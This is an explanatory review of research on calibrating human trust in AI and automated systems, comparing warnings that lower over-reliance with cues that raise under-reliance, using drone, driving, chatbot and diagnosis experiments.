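# Lowering Over-Trust and Raising Under-Trust in AI: Whether Calibration Cues Work Equally Well in Both Directions

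## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of correction

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system to what the system can actually do. The idea developed in engineering research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that give advice, such as chatbots, diagnostic tools and route planners. People can rely on automated systems too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), traced both kinds of failure partly to trust that did not match the system's capabilities.

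Designers can try to correct over-reliance with warnings and under-reliance with encouragement. A common view is that warnings work but also lead people to ignore good advice, while encouragement has little effect on people who distrust algorithms.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the system will help them reach their goal. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting a piece of advice or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See describe several steps between the two. What a person knows about a system shapes their attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it. They act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Someone may also use a tool they doubt because they have even less confidence in their own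 ability.

The gap between trust and reliance can be wide. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. A newer fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), found a somewhat stronger link. Trust correlated moderately (0.425) with following the AI's recommendation, but accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. One participant who distrusted the system described checking its claims, which is not the same as rejecting them.

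People's reliance on a system can also fail to match how good it is, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time.

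The difference between trust and reliance matters for reading the research because researchers use the two terms loosely. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, typically by varying how good the system is and counting how often users go along with it. A paper on "trust" may therefore report only users' behaviour or only their answers to a questionnaire.

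### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong or worse than the user. Under-reliance, or disuse, is rejecting the system when it is right or better than the user. For example, a driver who plans to take the main road home over-relies on a navigation app by following it onto a slower side road, and under-relies on it by staying on the main road when the app's side road is faster.

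| | Driver follows the app | Driver ignores the app |
|---|---|---|
| **App is right** (the side road is faster) | Appropriate reliance: she misses the traffic jam | Under-reliance: she sits in the jam |
| **App is wrong** (the side road is closed) | Over-reliance: she has to turn round | Appropriate rejection: she gets home as planned |

Observers can learn about a driver's reliance on a navigation app mainly from trips on which the two disagree. If she already planned to take the side road it suggests, taking it isn't evidence that she relied on the app. Experimenters therefore tend to ask for the user's own answer first, then show the advice, then let the user revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found this kind of procedure in 20 of them. With a first answer on record, experimenters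 can count cases of over-reliance, in which a user switches from a correct answer to incorrect advice. They can also count under-reliance, which is keeping an incorrect first answer when the advice was correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these same counts and calls the second error "incorrect self-reliance".

The "worse than the user" part of the definition applies even when nobody can score individual answers, and it can lead to a different conclusion than scoring them would. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) compares success rates. A person over-trusts a system if they think it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse, and under-trusts it in the reverse case. If the app beats the driver's own judgement on nine trips out of ten, she is right to follow it every time by this measure, but scoring each trip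 separately counts the tenth as over-reliance. Both measures are valid, but a designer who confuses them may "correct" a driver whose habit was already the best one available to her.

Relying too little on AI can cause serious harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it tends to look like prudence.

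### Lowering cues and raising cues

A calibration cue is a message, signal or interface change meant to bring trust closer to the system's actual reliability. Lowering cues are meant to reduce reliance, and raising cues are meant to increase it.

Okamura and Yamada's experiment contains a clear lowering cue. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose, at each checkpoint, whether to let it look for potholes automatically or to inspect the picture themselves. In good weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. In bad weather it dropped to 50%, below what people could manage by eye. If a participant kept choosing it regardless, some of them saw a balloon near the button for two seconds with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." (Other groups got a warning sign, a falling tone or a drone with cartoon eyes.)

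In principle, the method covers both directions, but this experiment tested only lowering trust. To raise it, a participant who insisted on inspecting every picture by hand in clear weather could be shown a message that the automatic inspection gets nine in ten right under these conditions.

The drone's screen also carried a permanent reliability indicator, and designers can choose to show such information all the time. However, constant monitoring can add to the user's workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. This is why there is interest in adaptive cues, which appear only when the software detects over-trust or under-trust.

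A recent prototype has cues for both directions in one loop. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, legal and financial scenarios that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates how trustworthy the system is. The other estimates how much the user trusts it, and draws mainly on whether the user adopts the chatbot's output. The software subtracts the system's score from the user's:

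$$\Delta = \text{user's trust} - \text{system's trustworthiness}$$

If $\Delta$ rises above a set limit, the program registers over-trust, and if it falls below the negative of that limit, the program registers under-trust. The result determines which warning the user sees and what kind of extra instruction the language model receives. The weakness is the trustworthiness score, which is based on a human observer's judgement of events during the session, not on measurements of the answers. If the score is too low, the chatbot will warn people against advice they should have taken.

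De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, use *trust dampening* for methods that reduce excessive trust and *trust repair* for methods that raise trust when it is too low. They drew on John Gottman's research on couples, which had identified strategies for both situations. In their model, a robot estimates what its human partner believes about its abilities and steps in, for instance with an explanation or apology, when it infers that the partner is mistaken. The term "repair" fits best after a failure, but people who have never tried a system may also need a cue that raises their trust, even though nothing has damaged it.

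### Discrimination and the reliance threshold

Discrimination is the user's ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The reliance threshold is how convincing advice must be before the user accepts it. A calibration cue can change either one, and the results are very different.

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no questions. Each piece contradicts the user's initial answer, and 80 are right. The numbers in this example are invented, but they closely follow the standard model of such decisions.

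| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 72 | 12 | 20 |
| Strict threshold, same discrimination | 56 | 6 | 30 |
| Lenient on right advice, better discrimination | 72 | 6 | 14 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold halves the bad advice the user accepts, from 12 pieces to 6, but the user also rejects 16 more pieces of good advice. These extra rejections don't mean the user has made a mistake. Some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look doubtful, so a person who demands more of every answer will reject more of both. Only better discrimination between right and wrong answers would let the user block the same bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

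Whether the strict threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the assistant is right. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a right one (16 divided by 6), the strict threshold is better even in this example. If the assistant were right only half the time, the same shift would lead people to refuse 15 more wrong answers and 10 more right ones. The usual warning that a system "can make mistakes" doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can only move the threshold unless it gets people to check more carefully.

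The model behind the table is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for faulty AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, adapted their approach to advice-taking. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a user follows and $F$ the share of wrong advice. Then

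$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first quantity, $d'$, measures discrimination: at zero, the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. The second, $c$, gives the threshold: above zero the user leans towards rejecting advice, below zero towards accepting it. The first two rows of the table both have a $d'$ of about 1. Only $c$ differs.

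Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks that ranged from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer 20% of the time and kept their own the other 80%. These adoption rates give a $d'$ of roughly 0.4 and a $c$ of roughly 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance to take advice. The datasets differed widely, so the pooled figures don't describe a typical user of every system. But they do show that an 80% rejection rate for bad advice can come mostly from rejecting advice in general.

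Persuasive conversation may make it even harder for people to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, and the advantage appeared only among people who had felt very confident in their first answer.

Measuring only overall accuracy can miss these shifts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who received an AI recommendation were about as accurate as those who worked with a different design, but they needed less evidence before they accepted a conclusion.

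### The claimed asymmetry in three parts

The view that warnings overshoot and encouragement fizzles bundles together three claims, and an experiment can support one of them while contradicting another.

1. Lowering cues move behaviour more than raising cues do.
2. Lowering cues spill over onto good advice, so that users reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.
3. Raising cues fail against algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

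Testing the claim about size requires comparing both cues on the same kind of task, with similar room for reliance to rise or fall. Someone who already accepts 95% of a system's advice can accept much less of it but only slightly more, so a warning will appear to have a larger effect than an encouragement, however they are worded. The comparison also has to measure reliance, because trust ratings responded much faster than behaviour in the studies that Patton and Wickens reviewed.

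To measure spillover, experimenters have to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. If a cue lowers trust without changing how well people tell right advice from wrong, threshold reasoning predicts that they will also reject more right advice. It likewise predicts that a cue that raises trust without changing this ability will lead people to accept more wrong advice. A warning that makes people reject some right advice is therefore evidence of an asymmetry only if raising cues reliably cause less spillover, or none.

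The claim about algorithm aversion concerns people who have watched a system fail and gone back to doing the work themselves, so a fair test has to find those people first. Many other users prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and if an encouragement has no effect on them, that is little evidence about how it would affect the averse group. A cue meant to raise trust might also work on people who underuse a tool because nobody told them how accurate it is, but fail on someone who knows the figures and still doesn't want the tool.

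## Finding out whether users trust the system too much or too little

Before choosing a cue, a designer has to know whether users trust the system too much or too little, and an average trust rating can easily mislead. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature. Trust got the lowest average score of anything in the survey, yet 22 of the 63 said they would accept the tool's summaries and reports without checking them. A cue that encourages trust would be wrong for those 22, even though the low average might suggest that users need one.

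### Comparing the system with the user

The drone experiment by Okamura and Yamada used a test that doesn't depend on ratings. It involves four quantities:

- $P_{auto}$: the chance that the system does the task correctly
- $P_{man}$: the chance that the user does it correctly by hand
- $P_{trust}$: the user's estimate of $P_{auto}$
- $\hat{P}_{man}$: the user's estimate of $P_{man}$, in other words their self-confidence

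The user over-trusts the system when

$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

and under-trusts it when

$$P_{trust} < \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

To apply the test, the designer first compares the two success rates on the same task under the same conditions. This shows whether the second inequality in each pair holds. The designer then checks whether the user delegates. Nobody can observe $P_{trust}$ or $\hat{P}_{man}$ directly, but users presumably hand over the task when they think the system will do it better and keep it when they don't.

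The pothole inspections give a case for each direction:

| | Good weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic inspection is right | 90% | 50% |
| Manual inspection is right | about 81% | about 86% |
| User delegates | Appropriate | Over-trust |
| User inspects by hand | Under-trust | Appropriate |

Participants who got no warnings showed over-trust by delegating 78% of the later bad-weather inspections, despite the thunderstorm and an indicator that showed the drop in reliability. In good weather, the same people did 15% of inspections by hand, which the test counts as under-trust. They erred in both directions within a few minutes, so labeling each user only once would be a mistake.

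Averaging accuracy over all weather would also be a mistake. If the weather were bad half the time, the automatic inspection would be right 70% of the time overall and people about 84%. A designer who saw only those totals would discourage all delegation, even in clear weather, when the automatic inspection is more accurate than people.

A single choice to delegate is weak evidence of over-trust, since people sometimes delegate out of curiosity. The experiment's software therefore flagged over-trust only if the participant had delegated at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. Estimating $P_{man}$ is harder, because the manual success rates come from inspections that people chose to do by hand, and those who kept delegating may have been worse at inspecting. Okamura and Yamada suggest collecting the figures in trial runs, which would work best if everyone did some of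 the task manually.

People also delegate for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time, so Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor $\gamma$, which is below 1 for someone with a reason to avoid manual work and above 1 for someone with a reason to prefer it. In bad weather, $\gamma$ would have to fall below about 0.58 (0.50/0.86) before delegation stopped counting as over-trust. In good weather, a $\gamma$ of just over 1.11 is enough to make manual inspection reasonable. An operator who wants to stay in practice could easily be above that, so the under-trust label is less certain than the over-trust label.

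### When high trust is justified

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and its user, who is right 70% of the time, believes the system is right 99% of the time. She should still delegate despite her overestimate, so this isn't over-trust under the inequalities. If a warning led her to do a random ten of every hundred tasks herself, she would get two or three more wrong. Her overestimate becomes a problem only if the system's accuracy falls below hers and she doesn't notice.

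*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a 2019 study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at the task than the people were that even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers could barely do better than following the AI every time, so almost any rejection of its advice was likely to be a mistake.

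### Asking users how much they trust the system

The user's level of trust is more informative when the two success rates are close. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

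Srinivasan and Thomason then looked at the next problem on which the person and the AI disagreed. Half the laypeople had an overconfident AI. Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. When trust was higher, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected fewer of its right ones (−0.90 to −0.74).

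Among the doctors, the pattern looked like this:

| When doctor and AI disagreed | At the extreme | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong AI diagnosis | 26% (high trust) | 8% |
| Rejected a right AI diagnosis | 68% (low trust) | 40% |

The correlations look stronger than they are because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all decisions made at each trust level and correlated the resulting rates, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. This probably helps explain why their figures are so far above the 0.425 in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*. Srinivasan and Thomason also didn't assign doctors to high or low trust, so the doctors who reported low trust may have differed in other ways.

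The "otherwise" column shows that doctors rejected two in five correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, even when their trust wasn't low. A designer who focused on the jump from 8% to 26% could miss this general reluctance.

It is less clear whether this reluctance reduced accuracy. The AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for doctors working alone and 67% for laypeople. By Okamura and Yamada's test, a doctor who always deferred to this AI would narrowly over-trust it, while a layperson who never deferred would narrowly under-trust it. Both could do better by deferring selectively, since the AI also showed how confident it was.

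### Inferring trust from behaviour

Few products can ask for a trust rating after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They tested five methods, including taking the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, keeping a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and fitting a regression model to earlier sessions. The best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings. None of the five had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of high or low trust.

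F1 combines two measures of a detector. Precision is the share of flagged moments that are real, and recall is the share of real moments that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. Suppose there are 100 moments of low trust, and a detector flags 50 of them plus 50 moments when trust wasn't low. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. If each flag triggered an encouragement, half of the encouragements would go to people who didn't need one, and half of the people who needed one wouldn't get it. A detector that flagged only 33 of the 100 moments, with no false alarms, would also score about 0.5. It would miss two-thirds of the low-trust moments but wouldn't misdirect any encouragements, so a designer should look at precision and recall separately.

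Four of the five methods also need to know whether the AI's past answers were right, which a live chatbot often can't establish.

More detailed behavioural data may eventually help identify misplaced trust. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. People who let more errors into their final work tended to paste large blocks without editing and to keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some paused and questioned a wrong answer but then adopted it. However, a tight deadline or low motivation can produce much of the same behaviour, and the study had too little data to build a predictive model. The chatbot also supplied misinformation in every task, and someone who quickly pastes a correct answer could behave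 in much the same way.

Predicting whether people will follow advice seems easier. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied students who used ChatGPT during quizzes. Their best models predicted with 78% accuracy whether a student followed ChatGPT's advice, compared with 52% for always guessing "yes". Such predictions help measure reliance, but they don't show whether the student was right to follow the advice.

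### The wrong rate or the wrong choices

Even when a study correctly finds over-reliance, a cue that lowers trust may not help. Users may be following the system too often, or about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues developed a way to measure the loss from each problem separately.

A user's reliance level is the share of disagreements with the system in which they go with its answer. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Users above that level over-rely on the system, and users below it under-rely.

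The cost calculation needs four scores. $R_0$ is the score from always following whichever of the two, user or system, is better overall. $R$ is the ideal decision-maker's score. $R_m$ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the system as often as the real user does. $B$ is the real user's score. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

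Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions on which a user and a system disagree:

| | Times the system's answer is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system ($R_0$) | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker ($R$) | 60 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker at the user's rate ($R_m$) | 70 | 78 |
| Real user ($B$) | 70 | 64 |

The user over-relies on the system, following it 70 times instead of 60. But she loses only 2 correct answers this way (a reliance loss of 10%), while she loses 14 by following it on the wrong questions (a discrimination loss of 70%).

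A warning that brought her down to the "right" rate without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones might even lower her score. Her score of 64 means she follows 47 right answers and 23 wrong ones. If she rejected ten of those 70 at random, she would reject about seven right answers and avoid only about three wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment on law-school admission questions, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they encouraged over-reliance. People did rely on the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

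The size of that loss is uncertain because the main calculation gives the ideal decision-maker an unrealistically good idea of which answer is right. But Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate, and the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled in 2026 also showed weak discrimination. In practice, the two losses aren't fully separate, because a change aimed at one will probably affect the other.

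### Differences between groups and settings

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with and without a suggestion from GPT-4. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was right on 16 out of every 20.

| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors on items the AI got wrong** | | |
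| Without AI | 52% | 54% |
| With the AI's answer | 66% | 76% |
| **Errors on items the AI got right** | | |
| Without AI | 25% | 22% |
| With the AI's answer | 21% | 13% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | |
| Without AI | 70% | 71% |
| With the AI's answer | 70% | 74% |

By Okamura and Yamada's test, neither the laypeople nor the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study trusted the AI enough, because it was right 80% of the time and both groups were right only about 70% of the time on their own. Chen and colleagues concluded that laypeople leaned towards over-reliance and tutors towards under-reliance, which is fair as a description of how the groups differed from each other.

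People got about half of those items wrong without any AI, so the error rates of 66% and 76% are less alarming than they look. Because the laypeople were more willing to follow the AI, they made some extra errors on the 4 items it got wrong but avoided more on the other 16. A designer who saw only the 76% might warn them against relying on the AI and make them less accurate.

Expertise may not explain the whole difference, since the tutors were 22 years old on average and the laypeople 39. Trust may also have built up because the AI's first five suggestions were correct in every condition.

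The quiz study by Zheng and colleagues took place in a more natural setting. In autumn 2023, students in a peer-tutoring programme spent 30 minutes with ChatGPT instead of their usual human tutors. Students got a question wrong after ignoring correct, relevant advice in 46 of the 315 conversations, and after following wrong advice in only 13, so under-reliance seems to be by far the bigger problem.

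The totals, however, also depend on how often ChatGPT was right. It gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56, so each kind of failure happened in about 22–23% of the conversations where it could have. Students followed 62% of the right advice (131 of 212) and 54% of the wrong advice (30 of 56), so they barely distinguished between the two. Even this small gap is uncertain, because another AI model labelled most of the conversations, and its labels matched human labels only a little over 85% of the time.

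Encouraging these students to follow ChatGPT might not have raised their marks much. Those who followed correct, relevant advice got the question right half the time, compared with 43% of those who ignored it. In 66 conversations, students followed good advice and still gave a wrong answer, so a trust cue wouldn't have helped them. The students had little experience with ChatGPT in 2023, and today's students may not be as reluctant to follow it.

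### What happens when the direction is misjudged

The hiring, legal and financial chatbot built by Ding and colleagues shows how easily software can misjudge whether users trust a system too much or too little. Their program used the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, 0.925, as the starting score for the system's trustworthiness. The users' starting trust scores, from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the program classed all 15 users as under-trusting before they had exchanged any messages with the chatbot.

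These users weren't especially distrustful; they rated their general willingness to trust such a system at about 5 out of 7. The gap came from subtracting two numbers that measured different things. But the message for under-trust told users that the system "performs well in general" and that they could rely on it. The program could encourage people to trust a chatbot with legal or financial work without evidence of how well the chatbot did it. Ding and colleagues now recommend starting from evidence about the task at hand, or leaving the user's status undefined until there is enough evidence to judge.

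A misdirected cue does more harm the more the user and the system differ in accuracy. In the pothole task, a warning that moved 100 good-weather inspections from the drone to people would result in about 9 fewer correct inspections. Encouragement that moved 100 bad-weather inspections from people to the drone would result in about 36 fewer.

A mistaken warning can be harder to undo, though. Okamura and Yamada point out that people need new evidence to correct their trust, and often can't get it without first changing what they do. Their participants saw the drone's result only when they chose automatic inspection. Someone who stopped delegating because of a mistaken warning would then see no more of its results, and may never learn that the drone was the better inspector.

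## What experiments found when they corrected trust in both directions

Few experiments seem to have tried both corrections on the same task, which a fair test of the claimed asymmetry requires. Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, reviewed ways of correcting people's trust in robots and AI and sorted experiments by whether they aimed to lower trust (dampening) or raise it (promoting). The dampening list includes an experiment that pushed people to think harder about an AI's advice, and the promoting list includes one in which a robot admitted its mistakes. Comparing results across the two lists also means comparing different tasks, systems and measures.

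The exceptions include experiments with simulated drones, automated cars, and an AI that advised people on science questions and medical diagnoses.

### The same sentence for both errors

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, extended their pothole task so that people could either over-trust or under-trust the automation. Seventy online participants each guided a drone past 24 checkpoints, again choosing between automatic and manual inspection. The weather changed every eight checkpoints. Half the participants flew through good weather, then a storm, then good weather again, while the other half started and finished in a storm.

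The automatic inspection was slightly more accurate than people in good weather and much less accurate in a storm. It was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a storm. Okamura and Yamada asked a separate group of 32 people to inspect pictures without automatic help, and they were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm.

In each half, some participants got the cue "This choice might not be a good idea". The software now flagged both over-trust and under-trust in the drone the way it had previously flagged over-trust. The cue's wording was the same for both errors, so it can't explain any difference between the two directions. The control groups got no cue, but everyone could still see the reliability indicator.

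Okamura and Yamada tested whether each group changed its behaviour when the weather changed. At the first change, both cue groups did so significantly and neither control group did, which they took as evidence that the cue worked in both directions. This doesn't directly compare people who got the cue with people who didn't. Subtracting the control group's average from the cue group's gives a better idea of what the cue itself did:

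| Weather | Better method | By hand, no cue | By hand, with cue | Difference | Change in wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good weather first** | | | | | |
| Good | Automatic | 23% | 19% | −4 points | −17% |
| Storm | By hand | 28% | 50% | +22 points | −31% |
| Good | Automatic | 26% | 22% | −4 points | −15% |
| **Storm first** | | | | | |
| Storm | By hand | 46% | 45% | −1 point | +2% |
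| Good | Automatic | 32% | 22% | −10 points | −31% |
| Storm | By hand | 63% | 71% | +8 points | −22% |

In both middle periods, the cue group made just under a third fewer wrong choices than the control group. The drop was larger in percentage points for over-reliance (22) than for under-reliance (10) because the control group had more wrong choices to correct in the storm. It wrongly delegated 72% of inspections there, and wrongly did 32% by hand in the middle good-weather period.

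People who trusted the drone too much also saw the cue more often. It appeared at 31% of checkpoints in storms and 15% in good weather. The extra reminders could explain part of the larger effect.

Including the other periods narrows the gap further. Averaged over all three storm periods, the cue moved behaviour by about 10 points in the right direction, compared with 6 points over the three good-weather periods. In the opening storm, the cue appeared at half of the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints, but people who saw it did no more inspections by hand over the whole period than people who didn't.

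These differences are imprecise because each group had only 14 to 21 people. The 22-point difference is about twice its standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The 10-point difference is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the comparison with the control group is only weak evidence that the cue corrected under-trust. The experiment is also far too small to show that the cue worked better in one direction than the other.

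Okamura and Yamada's instructions to participants probably made over-trust more likely. According to Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), participants who started in good weather read that the automatic inspection was "almost perfect, close to 100%", and those who started in a storm read that it was accurate. Both groups read that people inspecting by hand got about 75% right. They also read that the weather could affect reliability, but many still began with a reason to delegate.

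The warnings in the storm don't seem to have put people off the drone for long. Once the weather improved, people who had seen the cue inspected 22% of pictures by hand in both orders, slightly less than the control groups did. But this isn't a clean test of overshoot because the cue stayed active, and anyone who kept inspecting by hand in good weather soon saw a message to reconsider that choice as well.

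Fixing the two errors also brought benefits of very different sizes. Moving 22 of every 100 storm inspections from the drone to people should add about six correct answers, while moving 10 of every 100 good-weather inspections from people to the drone should add only about half of one. A designer who counted only correct answers could conclude that lowering trust works and raising it doesn't, even though the cue group made about 31% fewer wrong choices in both cases.

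The measured performance fits this rough calculation. Okamura and Yamada used $d'$ to measure how well the person and drone together told damaged road from sound road. In the middle periods, $d'$ in the storm was 1.29 with the cue and 1.02 without it. In good weather, it was 1.47 with the cue and 1.39 without it. The dissertation gives a smaller difference in the storm for the same groups (1.25 and 1.12), so even the gain in the storm is uncertain.

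### A task in which people took over too often

Okamura's dissertation also describes an experiment in which under-trust was the more common problem. Participants had to keep a drone on a 10-kilometre course. The automatic pilot steered unless they pressed the left or right key, and it took over again 1.5 seconds after their last key press. The course had three identical stretches, with good weather on the first and last and a storm on the middle one.

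The automatic pilot was 93% and 91% reliable in the two good-weather stretches and 69% reliable in the storm. A separate group who steered by hand managed about 80% throughout. Whenever participants in the cue group had spent most of the past 12 seconds in the worse mode, the software showed them a message that choosing "AUTO" or "MANUAL" might not be appropriate. Thirty-two people finished, 15 with the cue and 17 without.

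In good weather, people steered by hand much more than they should have. The control group did so for 67% of the first stretch and 57% of the last, compared with 51% and 48% for the group with the cue. In the storm, where steering by hand was the better choice, the cue group did it 74% of the time and the control group 69%.

These results are almost the reverse of those from the pothole task. The comparison below uses the middle periods of the pothole task and the first two stretches of the piloting task.

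| Task and error | Worse method, no cue | Worse method, with cue | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes: too much automation | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Potholes: too little automation | 32% | 22% | 10 points |
| Piloting: too much automation | 31% | 26% | 5 points |
| Piloting: too little automation | 67% | 51% | 16 points |

In each task, the cue had a larger effect on the error people made more often. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that lowering trust is easier than raising it. But the piloting groups were also small, and the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

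The results probably differed between the tasks because participants could see different things. The pothole participants never learned whether an inspection was correct, so they had little direct evidence of the drone's mistakes. The pilots watched the drone fly, and 40% said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had taken over when they thought it was about to leave the course. Okamura suggests that the drone's visible movements influenced people more than the reliability indicator did.

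Taking over so often seems to have made the flying worse. Without the cue, participants and the automatic pilot together strayed an average of 3.51 metres from the centre of the course. The automatic pilot strayed 2.72 metres when nobody intervened, and people who steered entirely by hand strayed 3.06 metres. With the cue, participants and the automatic pilot together strayed 2.39 metres, staying closer to the centre than either did alone. The difference between the cue and control groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

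### Warnings and encouragement in automated cars

Both drone experiments used nearly the same message for over-trust and under-trust. In practice, designers are more likely to write a warning for over-trust and an encouragement for under-trust. Azevedo-Sa (2020) tested that approach in automated driving, using software that inferred drivers' trust in the car from their behaviour and chose the message accordingly. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and drivers spent about 40% less time with trust that didn't match the car's abilities.

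This is evidence that encouragement sometimes works. It doesn't show whether encouragement works as well as warnings, because the 40% combines both directions and warnings could have produced most of it.

Drivers' behavior may also stay the same when their trust changes. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led some participants to over-trust an automated car and others to under-trust it. They then varied the system's accuracy (95%, 80% or 70%) without giving any corrective cue. In both groups, trust ratings quickly adjusted to the accuracy people experienced.

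Participants' behaviour still reflected their first impression. People in the over-trust group kept agreeing with the system more often, and those in the under-trust group switched their decisions less often. A designer who looked only at the ratings might conclude that experience had already corrected both over-trust and under-trust.

### Reasons for and against the AI's advice

Srinivasan and Thomason measured people's behaviour and gave them reasons to change it. After their preliminary study, they ran five experiments with the same procedure, in which participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

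The rating determined what the participant saw on the next problem. If the rating was below 5, the AI's answer came with a supporting explanation, three or four sentences arguing that the answer was correct. GPT-4o wrote these explanations in advance and was instructed to be convincing even when the answer was wrong. If the rating was above 8, the answer came with a counter-explanation, which kept the recommendation but gave one or two reasons for doubt. For example, in the case of a child with a fever and a hoarse voice, the counter-explanation kept the diagnosis of laryngitis but added that the location of the pain might suggest tonsillitis.

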